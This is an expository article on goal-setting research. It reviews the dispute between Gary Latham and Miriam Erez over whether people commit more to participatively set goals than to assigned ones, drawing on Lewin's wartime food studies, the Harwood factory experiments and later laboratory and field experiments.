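# Commitment to Assigned and Participatively Set Goals

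## What goal commitment is and three ways of setting a goal

Goal commitment is a person's determination to reach a goal and reluctance to abandon or lower it. Work psychologists have long disagreed about how managers can best obtain it, and in particular about whether people commit more strongly to goals they help set than to goals assigned to them.

Suppose a supervisor in an assembly shop wants each worker to finish 20 units an hour. She can order them to do it. She can give the same number and explain her reasons, for example that a large delivery is due on Friday and that the other shift already works at this rate. Or she can ask each worker what he thinks he can manage and agree on a number with him. Negotiating takes more time than giving an order, and it may not end at 20. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether it increases commitment enough to be worth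 the trouble, and their own studies had produced conflicting results. Their disagreement lasted until they tested the question together in experiments published in 1988.

### How goals affect performance

Their dispute took place within goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke began to develop in the 1960s and Latham extended through studies in workplaces. The theory's core finding is that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. In a typical experiment, one group has a number to reach and a comparison group, the do-best condition, has no target. In 2002, Locke and Latham summarized several statistical reviews and reported effect sizes between .42 and .80 for this comparison. The effect size here is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If workers in the do-best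 condition average 16 units an hour with a standard deviation of 4, workers with a specific, difficult goal would average 1.7 to 3.2 more units an hour.

*Goal Setting and Task Performance* (Locke, Shaw and colleagues, 1980) reviewed the research since 1968 and found that 90% of studies wholly or partly supported goal-setting theory. In all 24 field experiments on specific goals, people with specific, challenging goals either outperformed those who were trying to do their best or beat their own earlier results.

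The laboratory results on difficulty were less uniform. Harder goals improved performance in 25 experiments, improved it only under certain conditions in four, and made no difference in six. Some of the failures have likely explanations. In one, participants did sums for 15 minutes without knowing how fast they had to work to reach the goal. In another, some participants never accepted the goal that the experimenter assigned. Feedback also matters. In a 1977 experiment with a clerical task, Erez found that high goals helped only participants who could see how they were doing.

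Locke and colleagues described four mechanisms by which goals affect performance. A goal directs attention, so a worker with a target of 20 units watches the count and leaves the tidying for later. It mobilizes effort, so she works faster. It increases persistence, so she keeps up the pace late in the shift. And it motivates her to look for a strategy, such as laying out the parts before starting. This last mechanism complicates the dispute over participation, because people discussing a goal can also learn a better way of doing the job.

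### Assigned, participatively set and self-set goals

An assigned goal is one that someone else sets for the person. The supervisor's bare order and her explained request both set assigned goals, because she chooses the number whether or not she gives reasons for it. A participatively set goal is one that the person agrees on with a supervisor, an experimenter or a group. A self-set goal is one that the person chooses alone.

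Each method of setting a goal has a practical drawback. Gescheidle (1989), in *Toward an Understanding of Goal Commitment*, a thesis written for the US Air Force, observed that workers who set their own goals may choose ones too easy to serve the organization. Participation gives subordinates a say and still lets the supervisor keep the goal at an acceptable level, but it is the slowest method because the supervisor has to negotiate every goal that the subordinate does not readily accept. According to Gescheidle, researchers have concentrated on assigned and participative goals and have used self-set goals mainly as a comparison.

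The boundaries between the three ways of setting a goal are not always sharp. A supervisor who asks for opinions and then announces the figure she had already chosen has assigned the goal, even if she calls the process participative. A worker who may choose any figure between 19 and 21 has participated only slightly.

### Commitment, acceptance and compliance

Assigning a goal does not guarantee that anyone will pursue it. Locke and colleagues pointed out that a goal can hardly regulate what a person does if that person rejects it. If a worker is assigned a goal of 20 but privately adopts a goal of 17, then 17 is the better guide to his output.

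Goal acceptance is different from goal commitment. Acceptance is initial agreement to take on a goal that comes from someone else. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, written by exercise scientists for a professional body in Australia, describes it as whether an assigned goal seems reasonable and personally acceptable. It adds that someone can accept a difficult goal at first and still show little commitment to it later. For example, a worker might agree to a goal of 20 units on Monday but quietly settle for 17 by Wednesday.

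Gescheidle noted that several early researchers used "acceptance" and "commitment" interchangeably, so an older study of "acceptance" may have measured either one, and readers can tell which only from the wording of its questions. Later work usually distinguishes the two. In *Test of a Goal Model*, a dissertation on health programs, Kollar treats acceptance as initial agreement, commitment as a bond of dedication and responsibility, and goal difficulty as the level of performance sought.

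Compliance also differs from commitment. A worker may produce 20 units an hour because the supervisor is standing behind him, and slow down when she leaves. Van Lill, Roodt and De Bruin (2020), in *Is there a general factor in goal commitment?*, define compliance as a decision to acquiesce to a goal. They regard it as more driven by outside pressure than commitment is, and say commitment involves a willing dedication to the goal. While the pressure lasts, a researcher cannot tell the two apart from output alone, and has to ask people about their attitude to the goal or watch what they do once the pressure is off.

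Locke's original account from 1968, which Van Lill and colleagues quote, defines commitment as an unwillingness to abandon a goal, together with continued effort to reach it. This definition doesn't depend on who set the goal, so a worker can be willingly dedicated to a number that his supervisor picked. When a definition of commitment includes willingness, readers may assume that people can only comply with an assigned goal and can only be committed to one they chose. That assumption would settle the dispute over ways of setting goals by definition.

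### Measuring commitment

Researchers usually measure commitment by questionnaire. The standard instrument is a nine-item scale that John Hollenbeck, Charles Williams and Howard Klein published in 1989. People rate how far they agree with statements about a particular goal. One statement, paraphrased, is that they are strongly committed to pursuing the goal. Another is that they find it hard to take the goal seriously, where agreement indicates lower commitment.

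In his master's thesis, *The Role of Personality Traits on Goal Commitment*, Mellegers (2018) used the scale with students he had assigned a number of anagrams to solve in 15 minutes. He interrupted them twice to ask about their commitment. He meant to use a seven-item version of the scale but accidentally left out one item, so with each item rated from 1 to 5, scores could range from 6 to 30. The average was 22.4 at the first interruption and 21.6 at the second, so the students were moderately committed and, if anything, slightly less so later.

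Researchers have disputed whether the nine items measure a single thing. DeShon and Landis (1997), in *The Dimensionality of the Hollenbeck, Williams, and Klein (1989) Measure*, examined the scale in three studies of complex tasks. According to Van Lill and colleagues' summary, they concluded that it mixed two factors, commitment and people's thinking about whether they would attain the goal. The objection is serious because a worker on a hard job may care a great deal about a target and still doubt that he will reach it, and a scale that adds the two together will understate his commitment.

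Klein and his co-authors responded by bringing DeShon into the next study. *The assessment of goal commitment* (Klein et al., 2001) pooled 17 independent samples with 2,918 people. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers to a set of questions vary together as they should if one underlying attitude explains them. Five of the nine items met this standard. The five-item scale measured one thing equally well whether people answered early or late, whether the task was simple or complex, and whatever the origin of the goal.

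That last result matters most for the dispute over participation. If people read the questions differently when a goal is their own, a participative group might score higher without being more committed. The five-item scale gives some protection against this, but it came more than a decade after the 1988 experiments at the center of the dispute, so the researchers could not use it.

Researchers have since used the short version with, for example, coaching clients in *Change Process in Coaching* and sports teams in *Perception of team conflict and goal commitment over time*. Its internal consistency, or how closely a person's answers to the five items agree, was acceptable but not high, at .72 in the first study and .75 in the second (the maximum is 1).

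Researchers have not fully settled how goal commitment is structured. Van Lill and colleagues surveyed about 450 working adults in South Africa with 18 new questions on goals set by their managers, covering thoughts, feelings, dedication and intentions. One general factor accounted for much of what the answers had in common, and the separate facets accounted for a small remainder. They think earlier researchers may have narrowed the concept too much to get a tidy scale. Klein's later work instead used four questions that fit any object of commitment, such as a goal or an employer. In the version that Ohio State University provides, one of the four is about how far the person has chosen to be committed. A researcher comparing assigned with participatively set goals would need to handle that item with care, since respondents could easily confuse choosing to be committed with having chosen the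 goal.

Tubbs and Dahl proposed in 1991 replacing such questions with a discrepancy measure, which compares the assigned goal with the goal the person reports pursuing. The worker who was assigned 20 and is aiming for 17 has a discrepancy of three. Wright, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994), in *On the Meaning and Measurement of Goal Commitment*, rejected the claim that this measure improves on self-report, citing theoretical, practical and empirical problems. The measure also gives a perfect score to someone who is aiming for 20 but would drop the goal at the first setback, and it cannot apply to self-set goals, which have no assigned figure for comparison.

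### Self-efficacy

Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can reach given levels of performance on a particular task. It is easy to confuse with commitment, and the wording of the questions used to measure it is meant to keep the two separate. Imperial College London's *What is self-efficacy?* cites the psychologist Albert Bandura's rule that these questions should be about what people *can* do. What they *will* do is a matter of intention, which is much closer to commitment.

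Bandura's standard method is to have people rate their confidence at several levels of demand. A worker might be 100% sure of making 10 units an hour, 90% sure of 15, 70% sure of 20, 40% sure of 25 and 20% sure of 30. The average of these ratings, 64, can serve as his score. Covering a range keeps the score from depending on which goal the worker has. Suppose two workers have these same ratings, but one aims for 20 units and the other for 30. If each were asked only about his own goal, the first would answer 70 and the second 20. The second would look far less confident, although only their goals differ.

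Self-efficacy and commitment are related in practice, though not always closely. Mellegers found a correlation of .14 between them, so differences in one accounted for about 2% of the differences in the other. However, he measured general confidence in life, and confidence in the task at hand might well have shown a stronger link. In a survey at an Air Force organization, Gescheidle found that self-efficacy was one of five factors that significantly predicted commitment. Participation, which he had also expected to matter, was not one of them.

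### The problem of unequal goals

Goal difficulty is the level of performance that a goal demands relative to a person's ability. It differs from task difficulty because, as Locke and colleagues explain, the task is what a person has to do and the goal is how well or how fast they have to do it. Experimenters can unintentionally change both at once. Mellegers, for example, gave one group 20 anagrams of common words and the other 30 anagrams of rare ones, which made both the goal and the task harder for the second group.

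The main danger in studies of participation is that negotiation changes the goal itself. Harder goals generally produce better performance, so a group that negotiates a higher goal may do better for that reason alone. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that all three groups are equally able and that each extra unit in the goal adds half a unit to output.

| Group | Goal (units an hour) | Average commitment (1 to 5) | Output (units an hour) |
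|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | 20 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Participatively set goal | 24 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Assigned goal, at the negotiated level | 24 | 4.0 | 20 |

The third group shows that the supervisor could have gained the same two extra units an hour by assigning 24 in the first place. A comparison of only the first two groups would credit that gain to participation. Negotiation did help by uncovering a higher goal that the workers would accept, but it did not make them more committed.

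Comparing output can also hide a real gain in commitment. Suppose the workers bargain the goal down to 16. On the same assumptions, the lower goal alone would reduce output to 16. If greater commitment adds two units, they will produce 18, as many as the group with an assigned goal of 20.

Researchers usually correct for this by equalizing the goals, for example by giving each person in the assigned group the goal that a counterpart in the participative group negotiated. Differences in ability also need to be controlled. In two 1979 studies of clerical workers, Dossett, Latham and Mitchell found that harder goals went with better performance only among people who had helped to set them. According to Locke and colleagues, the three researchers suspected that ability explained this result, because the participative groups had considered each person's ability in setting goals and the assigned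 groups had not. The more capable clerks in the participative groups would then have had harder goals, and they would probably have performed better anyway.

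## The case that people commit more to goals they help to set

Miriam Erez held that when people have a say in a goal, they accept it more readily, commit to it more strongly, and perform better. The idea predates goal-setting theory and goes back to wartime research on food.

### Lewin's group decisions

The social psychologist Kurt Lewin wanted to know how to change what Americans ate. In one experiment, described in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), his team tried to get women in six Red Cross home-nursing classes in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to cook hearts, kidneys and brains. Three classes heard a lecture on the nutritional value, cost and preparation of these meats. The other three discussed why housewives like themselves might refuse to serve the meats, heard much the same information in condensed form, and then voted on trying one in the coming week.

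Interviewers visited every woman seven days later. Of the 44 women in the decision groups, 52% had served at least one of the three meats, compared with 10% of the 41 who had heard a lecture. Among the women who had never served any of them before, 29% of the 14 in the decision groups tried one, compared with none of the 11 in the lecture groups.

Lewin argued that a lecture leaves many courses of action open, whereas a decision commits a person to one. In his method, the women helped work out the problem, made an active choice, could see whether others agreed, and voted in front of the group. The lecture had none of these features, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also compared women who had a definite goal with women who had only heard advice, and Locke's later findings would predict a difference from that alone.

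A second experiment is much more relevant to the dispute over assigned goals. Ben Willerman, one of Lewin's staff, paired eight men's dormitories at the State University of Iowa by how much whole wheat bread their residents ate. In each pair, the residents of one dormitory discussed whether to eat more of it and chose a target for the following week. The residents of the other received a letter asking them to reach the target the first group had chosen. Both groups therefore had the same goal, a precaution that goal-setting researchers adopted only decades later.

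The records of bread consumption were poor. One dormitory was so keen that it told the waiter to put out only a few slices of white bread, which spoiled the comparison. The bakers also sometimes delivered too little of one kind. From these records, Lewin reported that the dormitories that chose targets of 66% and 90% whole wheat reached them and their partners did not. The students also rated their eagerness to succeed on a scale from −4 to +4. At the 66% target, the averages were 2.5 for the dormitory that had decided and 1.9 for the one that had received a request. At 90%, they were 2.8 and 2.0.

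Personal taste affected students' eagerness less when they had decided as a group. Among students who much preferred white bread, average eagerness was 3.3 in three of the dormitories that had made a group decision and 1.3 in those that had received a request. Lewin concluded that a group decision largely overrides individual likes and dislikes. However, he had data on only a few students, and the four who most strongly preferred white bread averaged only 1.5 even after a group decision.

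The fourth dormitory that made its own decision chose 100% whole wheat by a small majority after a bitter argument. More than half its members disliked the proposal, and their average eagerness was 1.0, compared with 2.0 in the dormitory that had received the same target by letter. The losing side had the target imposed on them by their housemates. Taking part in a decision evidently does little to make someone eager to pursue a goal he opposed.

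### The pajama factory

Lewin's associates took the method into industry at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation, which made pajamas in Marion, Virginia. Alex Bavelas, who had led the discussions about meat, had groups of workers there set their own output in 1942 and 1943. According to *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018), Lewin announced a substantial permanent increase in production, but by February 1944 he reported that production had fallen quite steeply. John French, who succeeded Bavelas, could not reproduce his results at first. French blamed his inexperience as a democratic leader and said that his results improved with his skill. He may have been right, but a researcher could use the same explanation for almost any failure.

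The famous Harwood experiment took place in 1947. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and French published it the next year as *Overcoming Resistance to Change*. Management was making small changes to several jobs and setting new piece rates, the amounts workers earned for each unit. Such changes usually led to complaints, slow work and resignations. Coch and French introduced the changes in different ways to different groups.

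| Group | Workers | How management introduced the change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18 | Told them that competition made it necessary, and took questions | Output stayed low; three workers quit within 40 days |
| Representation | 13 | Gave a fuller explanation; chosen representatives helped design the job and set the rates | Output recovered in about two weeks; nobody quit |
| Full participation | 8 and 7, in two groups | Gave a fuller explanation; every worker helped design the job and set the rates | Output recovered fastest, then rose about 14% above its old level; nobody quit |

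The more say the workers had, the better they did, as Erez's position would predict. About two and a half months after breaking up the control group, Coch and French brought its 13 remaining members together for another job change, this time with full participation. The same people who had resisted the first change quickly reached the required speed. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, emphasizes Coch and French's view that resistance comes from the context in which a change takes place and not from the individual. A worker who rejects a target may object to how it was set rather than to the number itself.

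This is impressive evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of participation. The control group consisted of pressers whom Lewin had already singled out for restricting output and turning on a colleague who produced too much. The first participating group consisted of folders, who did a different job. Management also gave the participating groups a more vivid explanation of why costs had to fall, showing them two garments and saying that one had sold for twice the price of the other a year earlier. And because these workers helped redesign the job, they may have ended up with a better way of doing it. Desmond and Wilson note that later replications at other Harwood plants and in Norway gave less support to the original hypotheses.

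### Imposed goals and fair procedures

In the 1980s Erez brought this line of thinking into goal-setting theory, working with Frederick Kanfer, a clinical psychologist who studied how people regulate their own behavior. In *The role of goal acceptance in goal setting and task performance*, Erez and Kanfer (1983) argued that the effect of a goal depends on whether the worker accepts it, and that managers can influence acceptance at several stages between setting a goal and reaching it. They held that people accept a goal more readily when it doesn't feel imposed.

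The thesis is about whether the worker feels that the goal was imposed, which doesn't depend only on who chose the number. A worker whose supervisor consults him only for show may well feel that she imposed the goal, and may also resent the pretense. If she openly sets the number but lets him decide how to spread the work over the day, he may feel much less pushed. On this view, participation is the most direct way to remove the feeling of imposition, but it doesn't always work and there are other ways.

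Christopher Earley and Ruth Kanfer gave a second reason to expect participation to help, drawing on research into procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. A person who loses a court case may still accept the verdict if the judge listened to her. Similarly, a worker who has had a say in a goal should regard it as fairer and accept it more readily, even if it is higher than he wanted. In Earley and Kanfer's 1985 experiment, students who could choose both their goal and their method accepted the goal more readily and performed better than students with less choice. That result fits the argument, although choosing a method might help performance for reasons unrelated to fairness.

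In an experiment published in 1990, they and Allan Lind tested the fairness argument more directly. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set their goal, some only after the goal was final, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterward judged it fairer than did those who had no say, even though they could no longer change the goal. People seem to value being heard partly for its own sake.

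Roberson, Moye and Locke (1999), in *Identifying a missing link between participation and satisfaction*, tested the same mechanism with 235 undergraduates, who worked on a class-scheduling task under assigned, self-set or participatively set goals. The students' sense of having participated affected their satisfaction through its effect on how fair they thought the procedure was. Locke's involvement is notable because he often doubted the benefits of participation. But satisfaction differs from commitment, since a worker can be content with how his supervisor set a goal of 20 units and still make little effort to reach it.

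### From participation to performance in two steps

Many earlier researchers had failed to find that participation improved performance. In 1985, Erez, Earley and Charles Hulin proposed a model to explain why, in which participation first raises acceptance of the goal and acceptance then raises performance. A researcher who measures participation and performance but not acceptance may easily miss the effect.

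An experiment can easily miss an effect of participation on performance that works through acceptance of the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that participation correlates .40 with acceptance, that acceptance correlates .30 with performance, and that participation affects performance in no other way. Participation then correlates .40 × .30, or .12, with performance. A researcher would need about 47 people for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between participation and acceptance at the usual level of statistical significance. She would need about 540 for the same chance of detecting the correlation between participation and performance, far more than most goal-setting experiments have had.

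The model also implies that participation can do little to raise commitment where nearly everyone would accept the goal anyway. If all the workers in the assembly shop would have taken on 20 units without complaint, there is no reluctance for negotiation to overcome.

Erez, Earley and Hulin tested the model in a laboratory study and a field study. People who had a say in their goals accepted them more readily than people with assigned goals, and those who accepted their goals more fully performed better. The two studies' procedures differed from Latham's in several ways, and commitment varied widely enough among participants for its link to performance to be detected.

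Other research also supported the second step. In a 1984 experiment, Erez and Isaac Zidon gave technicians and engineers increasingly difficult goals. As long as the participants accepted the goals, they performed better as the goals became harder. Once they rejected them, their performance fell as difficulty increased further. Acceptance therefore matters most for goals near the limit of what people can do, which are also the goals a supervisor is likely to have trouble getting people to accept. The experiment doesn't show that participation is the best way to gain that acceptance.

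### Having a say without a discussion

Lewin's method combined a discussion, a decision and a public vote, and researchers later tried to separate their effects. In 1955, Edith Bennett did this with students she was encouraging to volunteer for psychology experiments. Students were more likely to volunteer if they made a decision, and if they believed that most of their group had decided the same way. Group discussion and public commitment did not make them more likely to volunteer. Her result fits the divided dormitory in Iowa, whose members had plenty of discussion but very little agreement.

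Erez and Revital Arad (1986) applied a similar approach to goal setting. They separated a social element, group discussion, from a motivational one, involvement in setting the goal. People who negotiate a goal normally also discuss it, so Erez and Arad used a secret ballot to let some participants influence their group's goal without discussion. They also varied how much information people received about the task, which bears on the rival view that participation works by sharing knowledge.

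Erez and Arad concluded that involvement and discussion both contributed to the benefits of participation. The finding on involvement matters more to Erez's case. If people respond to having a say even when they exercise it alone and in secret, then pressure from colleagues and the embarrassment of backing out of a public promise cannot be the whole explanation. The finding also suggests that a supervisor might achieve part of what a long meeting does with a short anonymous vote. Erez and Arad disagree with Bennett about discussion, perhaps because their participants were setting a goal for work they were about to do, while Bennett's were only deciding whether to volunteer.

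### Evidence from different cultures

If people resist goals that feel imposed, their reaction should depend on what they are used to. An employee who has always taken orders may see nothing unusual in an assigned goal, but one who normally votes on workplace decisions may find it insulting. Erez tested this in Israel, where firms with very different traditions operated close together.

Erez's 1986 study compared three kinds of workplace. Private companies had the weakest tradition of participation. Companies belonging to the Histadrut, a federation of trade unions that also owned businesses, had a stronger one, and their workers were used to acting through representatives. The kibbutzim, collectively owned communities whose members made major decisions together, had the strongest. In each setting, Erez compared goals that management assigned, goals that workers' representatives helped to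 set and goals that the whole group helped to set. Performance was best with assigned goals in the private companies, with representatives' participation in the Histadrut companies and with group participation in the kibbutzim.

The results from the private companies count against the claim that participation works better everywhere, but they are consistent with the idea that people respond best to a procedure they regard as normal. They could also have other explanations, because Erez could not randomly assign people to grow up on a kibbutz, and workers in the three sectors may have differed in their jobs, pay or relations with management.

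Erez and Earley (1987) compared American students with Israeli students from cities and kibbutzim, using the same three methods of setting goals. In all the groups, students accepted goals more readily when they or their representatives had helped to set them. Culture affected performance only when the goals were extremely difficult, when the Israelis did markedly worse with assigned goals than the Americans.

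The Americans also preferred to have a say, but they worked about as hard without one. This matters for the dispute with Latham, who ran most of his experiments in North America. Two experimenters could report their results correctly and still disagree about participation. One who measured only performance in North America could easily conclude that it makes no difference, while one who used very hard goals in Israel could conclude that it matters a great deal.

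### Whether workers are owed a say

Some advocates defended participation on moral grounds, whatever its effect on output. In a 1984 article, the management scholar Marshall Sashkin called participative management an ethical imperative. He argued that people need some autonomy, meaningful work and contact with others, and that jobs which deny them these things damage their mental and physical health. Because managers have a duty not to harm the people who work for them, and participation meets those needs, he concluded that managers ought to provide it.

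Locke, David Schweiger and Latham replied in 1986 that participation is a management technique, not a moral duty. They argued that managers should use it where it is likely to help, for instance where subordinates know something the manager doesn't. The research did not show benefits consistent enough to justify a universal rule.

Their reply is strong against Sashkin's version of the argument, which rests on a factual claim about what harms people. If some workers do well with assigned goals, or would rather not attend meetings to set them, his premise doesn't hold for those workers. The reply is weaker against someone who thinks adults are entitled to a say in decisions about their working lives, because that claim doesn't depend on whether participation raises output.

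Lewin's circle defended democracy on grounds of efficiency rather than ethics. Desmond and Wilson point out that Lewin argued this way at Harwood. Warren Bennis, who admired Lewin, later wrote that he favored democracy "not because of some vague yearning for human rights" but because it was more efficient under certain conditions.

The difference mattered in practice at the factory. The workers had voted for a union in 1946, and it had the right to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a senior official of that union, said it did not know the experiment was taking place, although Harwood's owner, Alfred Marrow, thought this improbable. Management had already decided that productivity should rise, and the participating groups got no matching increase in pay. A union official could have questioned the example of the pajamas that had supposedly halved in price, since Desmond and Wilson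 note that US consumer prices in general rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. The groups that did best at Harwood had neither independent advice nor the chance to reject management's aim, and workers are presumably owed both if they are owed participation for its own sake.

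## The case that an assigned goal works as well

Gary Latham held that a specific, difficult goal improves performance about equally whether a supervisor assigns it or negotiates it with the employee. In his view, participation helps mainly when it produces a harder goal, and a supervisor can get the same benefit by assigning that harder goal. He came to this position gradually, and his first experiment on the question gave evidence against it.

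### Appraisals at General Electric

Some of the early evidence came from John French, an associate of Lewin's who had run the Harwood experiment with Coch. In the 1960s, French studied performance appraisals at General Electric with Herbert Meyer and Emanuel Kay. According to Smith and Rutigliano's *Scrap Your Performance Appraisal System*, the three researchers chose a site where appraisals ought to have worked well, because managers there judged people on their job responsibilities, not their personalities, and had intensive training in conducting the interviews.

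The interviews still went badly. Williams (1970), in *The Significance of Performance Appraisal in Improving Managerial Effectiveness*, notes that only two of the 92 people appraised thought their performance was below average. Most became defensive when their managers criticized them, and criticism made their later performance worse. Praise had little effect.

In a separate interview, managers asked some subordinates to propose their own goals for improvement and set the goals for others. Subordinates with more say generally achieved somewhat more, but having a goal at all made a bigger difference. About 10 to 12 weeks later, managers estimated that, on average, 65% of the improvement they had hoped for had taken place on problems that had led to a specific goal, compared with 27% on problems they had only discussed.

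Latham and Steele (1982), in *The Motivational Effects of Participation Versus Goal Setting on Performance*, warn against relying on this study. Its researchers did not always succeed in giving the participative group more say, had no objective measure of performance, and drew some conclusions without statistical support. Managers may also have set goals for the problems that were easiest to fix. The study mainly gave Latham a hypothesis to test.

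### From logging crews to engineers

Latham (2001) recalls that managers asked him how to motivate pulpwood workers, many of whom had not finished high school. He found an answer in Locke's laboratory experiments on specific, high goals. In 1975, he and Gary Yukl tried goal setting with 24 logging crews in the American South. Some crews agreed on a goal with their supervisor, their supervisor assigned goals to others, and the rest tried to do their best. The crews that helped set their goals cut significantly more wood per hour than either other group.

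However, these crews had also set higher goals than the supervisors assigned. Harder goals could explain the extra wood, but they couldn't easily explain why the participative crews reached their goals more often, since people normally reach hard goals less often than easy ones. Latham and Yukl inferred that participation had made the crews more willing to accept their goals, but they had not measured acceptance. In a second study in the same article, neither method had any effect. Latham and Yukl attributed this to a change of local management that left nobody with time for the program.

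Their next study, published in 1976, involved 45 typists. This time the assigned and participatively set goals turned out about equally hard, and the two groups typed about equally fast.

In a larger 1978 study, Latham, Terence Mitchell and Dennis Dossett studied goal setting among 132 engineers and scientists after their performance appraisals. Trained supervisors recorded how often each person behaved in desirable ways over the next six months. Only the people who had helped set their goals improved significantly more than the do-best and control groups. They had also set higher goals than the supervisors assigned to others. The researchers measured goal acceptance this time and found it was about the same whether goals were assigned or set jointly. They concluded that participation may matter only because it leads to higher goals.

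That was a reasonable reading, but participation and difficulty had risen together, so the study could not separate their effects. John Ivancevich's field research had the same limitation. In 1976 he compared sales staff who had assigned goals, sales staff who had helped set their goals, and an untrained group. Both goal-setting groups improved for about nine months, but neither method was consistently better, and the gains had largely faded after a year. In 1977 he compared setting goals with telling people to do their best, in one of the field experiments that Locke and colleagues counted in favor of specific goals.

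### Giving both groups the same goal

Latham equalized the goals by giving each person in the assigned group a number that someone else had negotiated. He and Lise Saari first tried this in 1979 with 60 students, who had to list as many ideas as they could. In each of the two groups with goals, 17 of the 20 students reached theirs, and the groups produced about the same number of ideas. Ten judges who did not know which group had written which list found no difference in quality.

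A weakness of this method was that a student who negotiates a goal can adjust it to her own ability, but the person assigned the same goal may find it far too easy or too hard. A later experiment for the Office of Naval Research, reported in *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* (Latham, Steele and Saari, 1981), addressed this problem and also varied goal difficulty separately from participation.

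Each of the 86 students worked alone, averaging sets of seven ratings of fictitious supervisors and turning each average into a letter grade. To make the task seem important, the experimenters said that a local company was checking its appraisal system and that accuracy mattered for the supervisors' pay and promotion. After a five-minute trial, students had 20 minutes to work out as many grades as they could.

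Students in the participative group chose a specific, difficult but attainable goal, and the experimenter asked them to reconsider only if it was extremely high or low compared with their trial score. The other three groups received goals without discussion. One received the participative group's goals at random. In another, each student received the goal of a participative student with a similar trial score. The last group received hard goals from the top quarter of those in the participative group.

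| Group | Average goal (grades) | Perceived influence over the goal (2 to 10) | Students who did not accept the goal | Average grades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatively set | 43 | 8.9 | 3 | 47 |
| Assigned, same goals at random | 43 | 4.5 | 5 | 46 |
| Assigned, same goals matched on ability | 43 | 4.1 | 2 | 47 |
| Assigned, hard goals | 55 | 4.0 | 4 | 53 |

The participative students clearly felt that they had more influence, an effect the General Electric researchers sometimes failed to produce. Yet after adjusting for trial scores, the three groups with equal goals completed almost the same number of grades. The students with hard assigned goals completed over six more than the participative group. That difference was statistically significant in a planned comparison, although the overall test of the four groups was not significant.

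The students who negotiated their goals finished about three grades more than they had aimed for, so they could probably have aimed higher. A supervisor who wanted output would have done better to assign the hard goals.

Latham and colleagues left the 14 students who did not accept their goals out of the performance figures, which favors Latham's side. Leaving them out makes sense for testing whether accepted goals work, but Erez expected participation to help by persuading people to accept goals they would otherwise reject. Participation seems to have done little of this here, since the table shows that three students rejected a participatively set goal and between two and five rejected their goals in each of the other groups.

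### The same comparison at work

In 1979, Dossett, Latham and Mitchell ran two comparisons with clerical staff. In the first, 60 typists took a selection test that an employer was trying out. Typists with assigned goals attempted about as many problems as those with participatively set goals, and more of them reached their goals. In the second, the researchers matched 28 typists on ability before dividing them into groups and setting goals for their ordinary work. At the first appraisal, the typists with assigned goals accepted them more readily and performed slightly better, but both differences later disappeared.

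Latham and Herbert Marshall ran another comparison at a government agency that wanted to define good supervision. Each employee had 20 minutes to list things that effective supervisors do and ineffective ones don't. Some employees chose their own goals for the length of the list, some agreed on one with a researcher, and some received a goal that a colleague had agreed on. The three groups accepted their goals about equally and wrote lists of similar length, whatever the employees' age, education or rank. (One of Latham's reports gives the number of employees as 57 and another as 76.)

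Within each group, employees with harder goals listed more behaviors. The correlation was .69 for self-set goals, .62 for participatively set goals and .74 for assigned goals. The correlation for assigned goals is the most informative. Differences in ability cannot easily explain it, because other people had negotiated those employees' goals, so the harder goals apparently made them list more behaviors.

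### Assembling paper toys

These experiments compared ways of setting goals, but participation can also mean having a say in how to do the work. Latham and Steele varied the two kinds of participation independently. They asked 72 students to imagine they worked in a small toy factory and gave them 20 minutes to staple paper into shapes. Half the students chose which toy to make, whether to build it whole or in parts, and when to take two one-minute breaks. The other half followed choices that earlier participants had made. Some students in each half then set a goal with the experimenter, some received one, and some simply did their best.

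To keep the assigned goals fair, the experimenters calculated them from each student's speed in a four-minute trial. Students who helped set their goals rated their influence over them at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 1.35 for students with assigned goals. The experimenters measured output by counting staples, which gave credit for partly finished toys. After correction for ability, students averaged 325 staples with participatively set goals, 318 with assigned goals and 292 in the do-best condition. Assigned goals produced about four-fifths of the improvement over the do-best condition that participatively set goals did, and the difference between the two kinds of goal was not significant. Having a say in how to do the work made no significant difference.

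This was the last in a series of eleven experiments. Assigned and participatively set goals were equally hard in nine of the series' comparisons, counting the 1976 typists and both groups with equal assigned goals in the arithmetic experiment. Eight of the nine showed virtually no lasting difference in performance. The exception was a 1979 experiment in which confusing instructions led the students who helped set their goals to ask more questions about the task.

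### Why people pursue goals they are given

These results suggest that people can commit to a goal without having a say in it. Older theories of management offer several reasons why they might.

Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that every employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders he follows without questioning the authority behind them. A worker in the assembly shop expects to be given work, and may see an order to make 20 units an hour as an ordinary part of the job. An order to make 40, or to work through the night, may fall outside the zone. Barnard thought the zone was wider when the benefits of belonging to the organization outweighed the burdens.

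The psychologist Rensis Likert thought that people work well when their relationship with a superior is supportive, meaning that it maintains their sense of personal worth. Likert also favored participation, but a supervisor can be supportive without negotiating. Latham and Saari translated his principle into simple behaviors, such as assuring people that they can do the task, encouraging questions, and asking them to do things instead of telling them. In the toy experiment, the experimenter also shook hands with every student and smiled. Latham had some evidence that this behavior matters, because students in the 1979 experiment with the confusing instructions set higher goals when the experimenter was supportive. But students thought the experimenter was fairly supportive even when he tried not to be, so that experiment was a poor test of the effects of a cold or hostile supervisor.

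Gerald Salancik, who studied commitment in organizations, pointed out that assigning someone a hard goal implies that he can reach it. A worker who has been making 17 units an hour may take a goal of 20 as a compliment. On this account, an assigned goal can raise self-efficacy and therefore willingness to try. The effect presumably depends on whether the worker believes that his supervisor knows what he can do. If she gives everyone the same goal without looking at their records, he learns little from it about his own ability.

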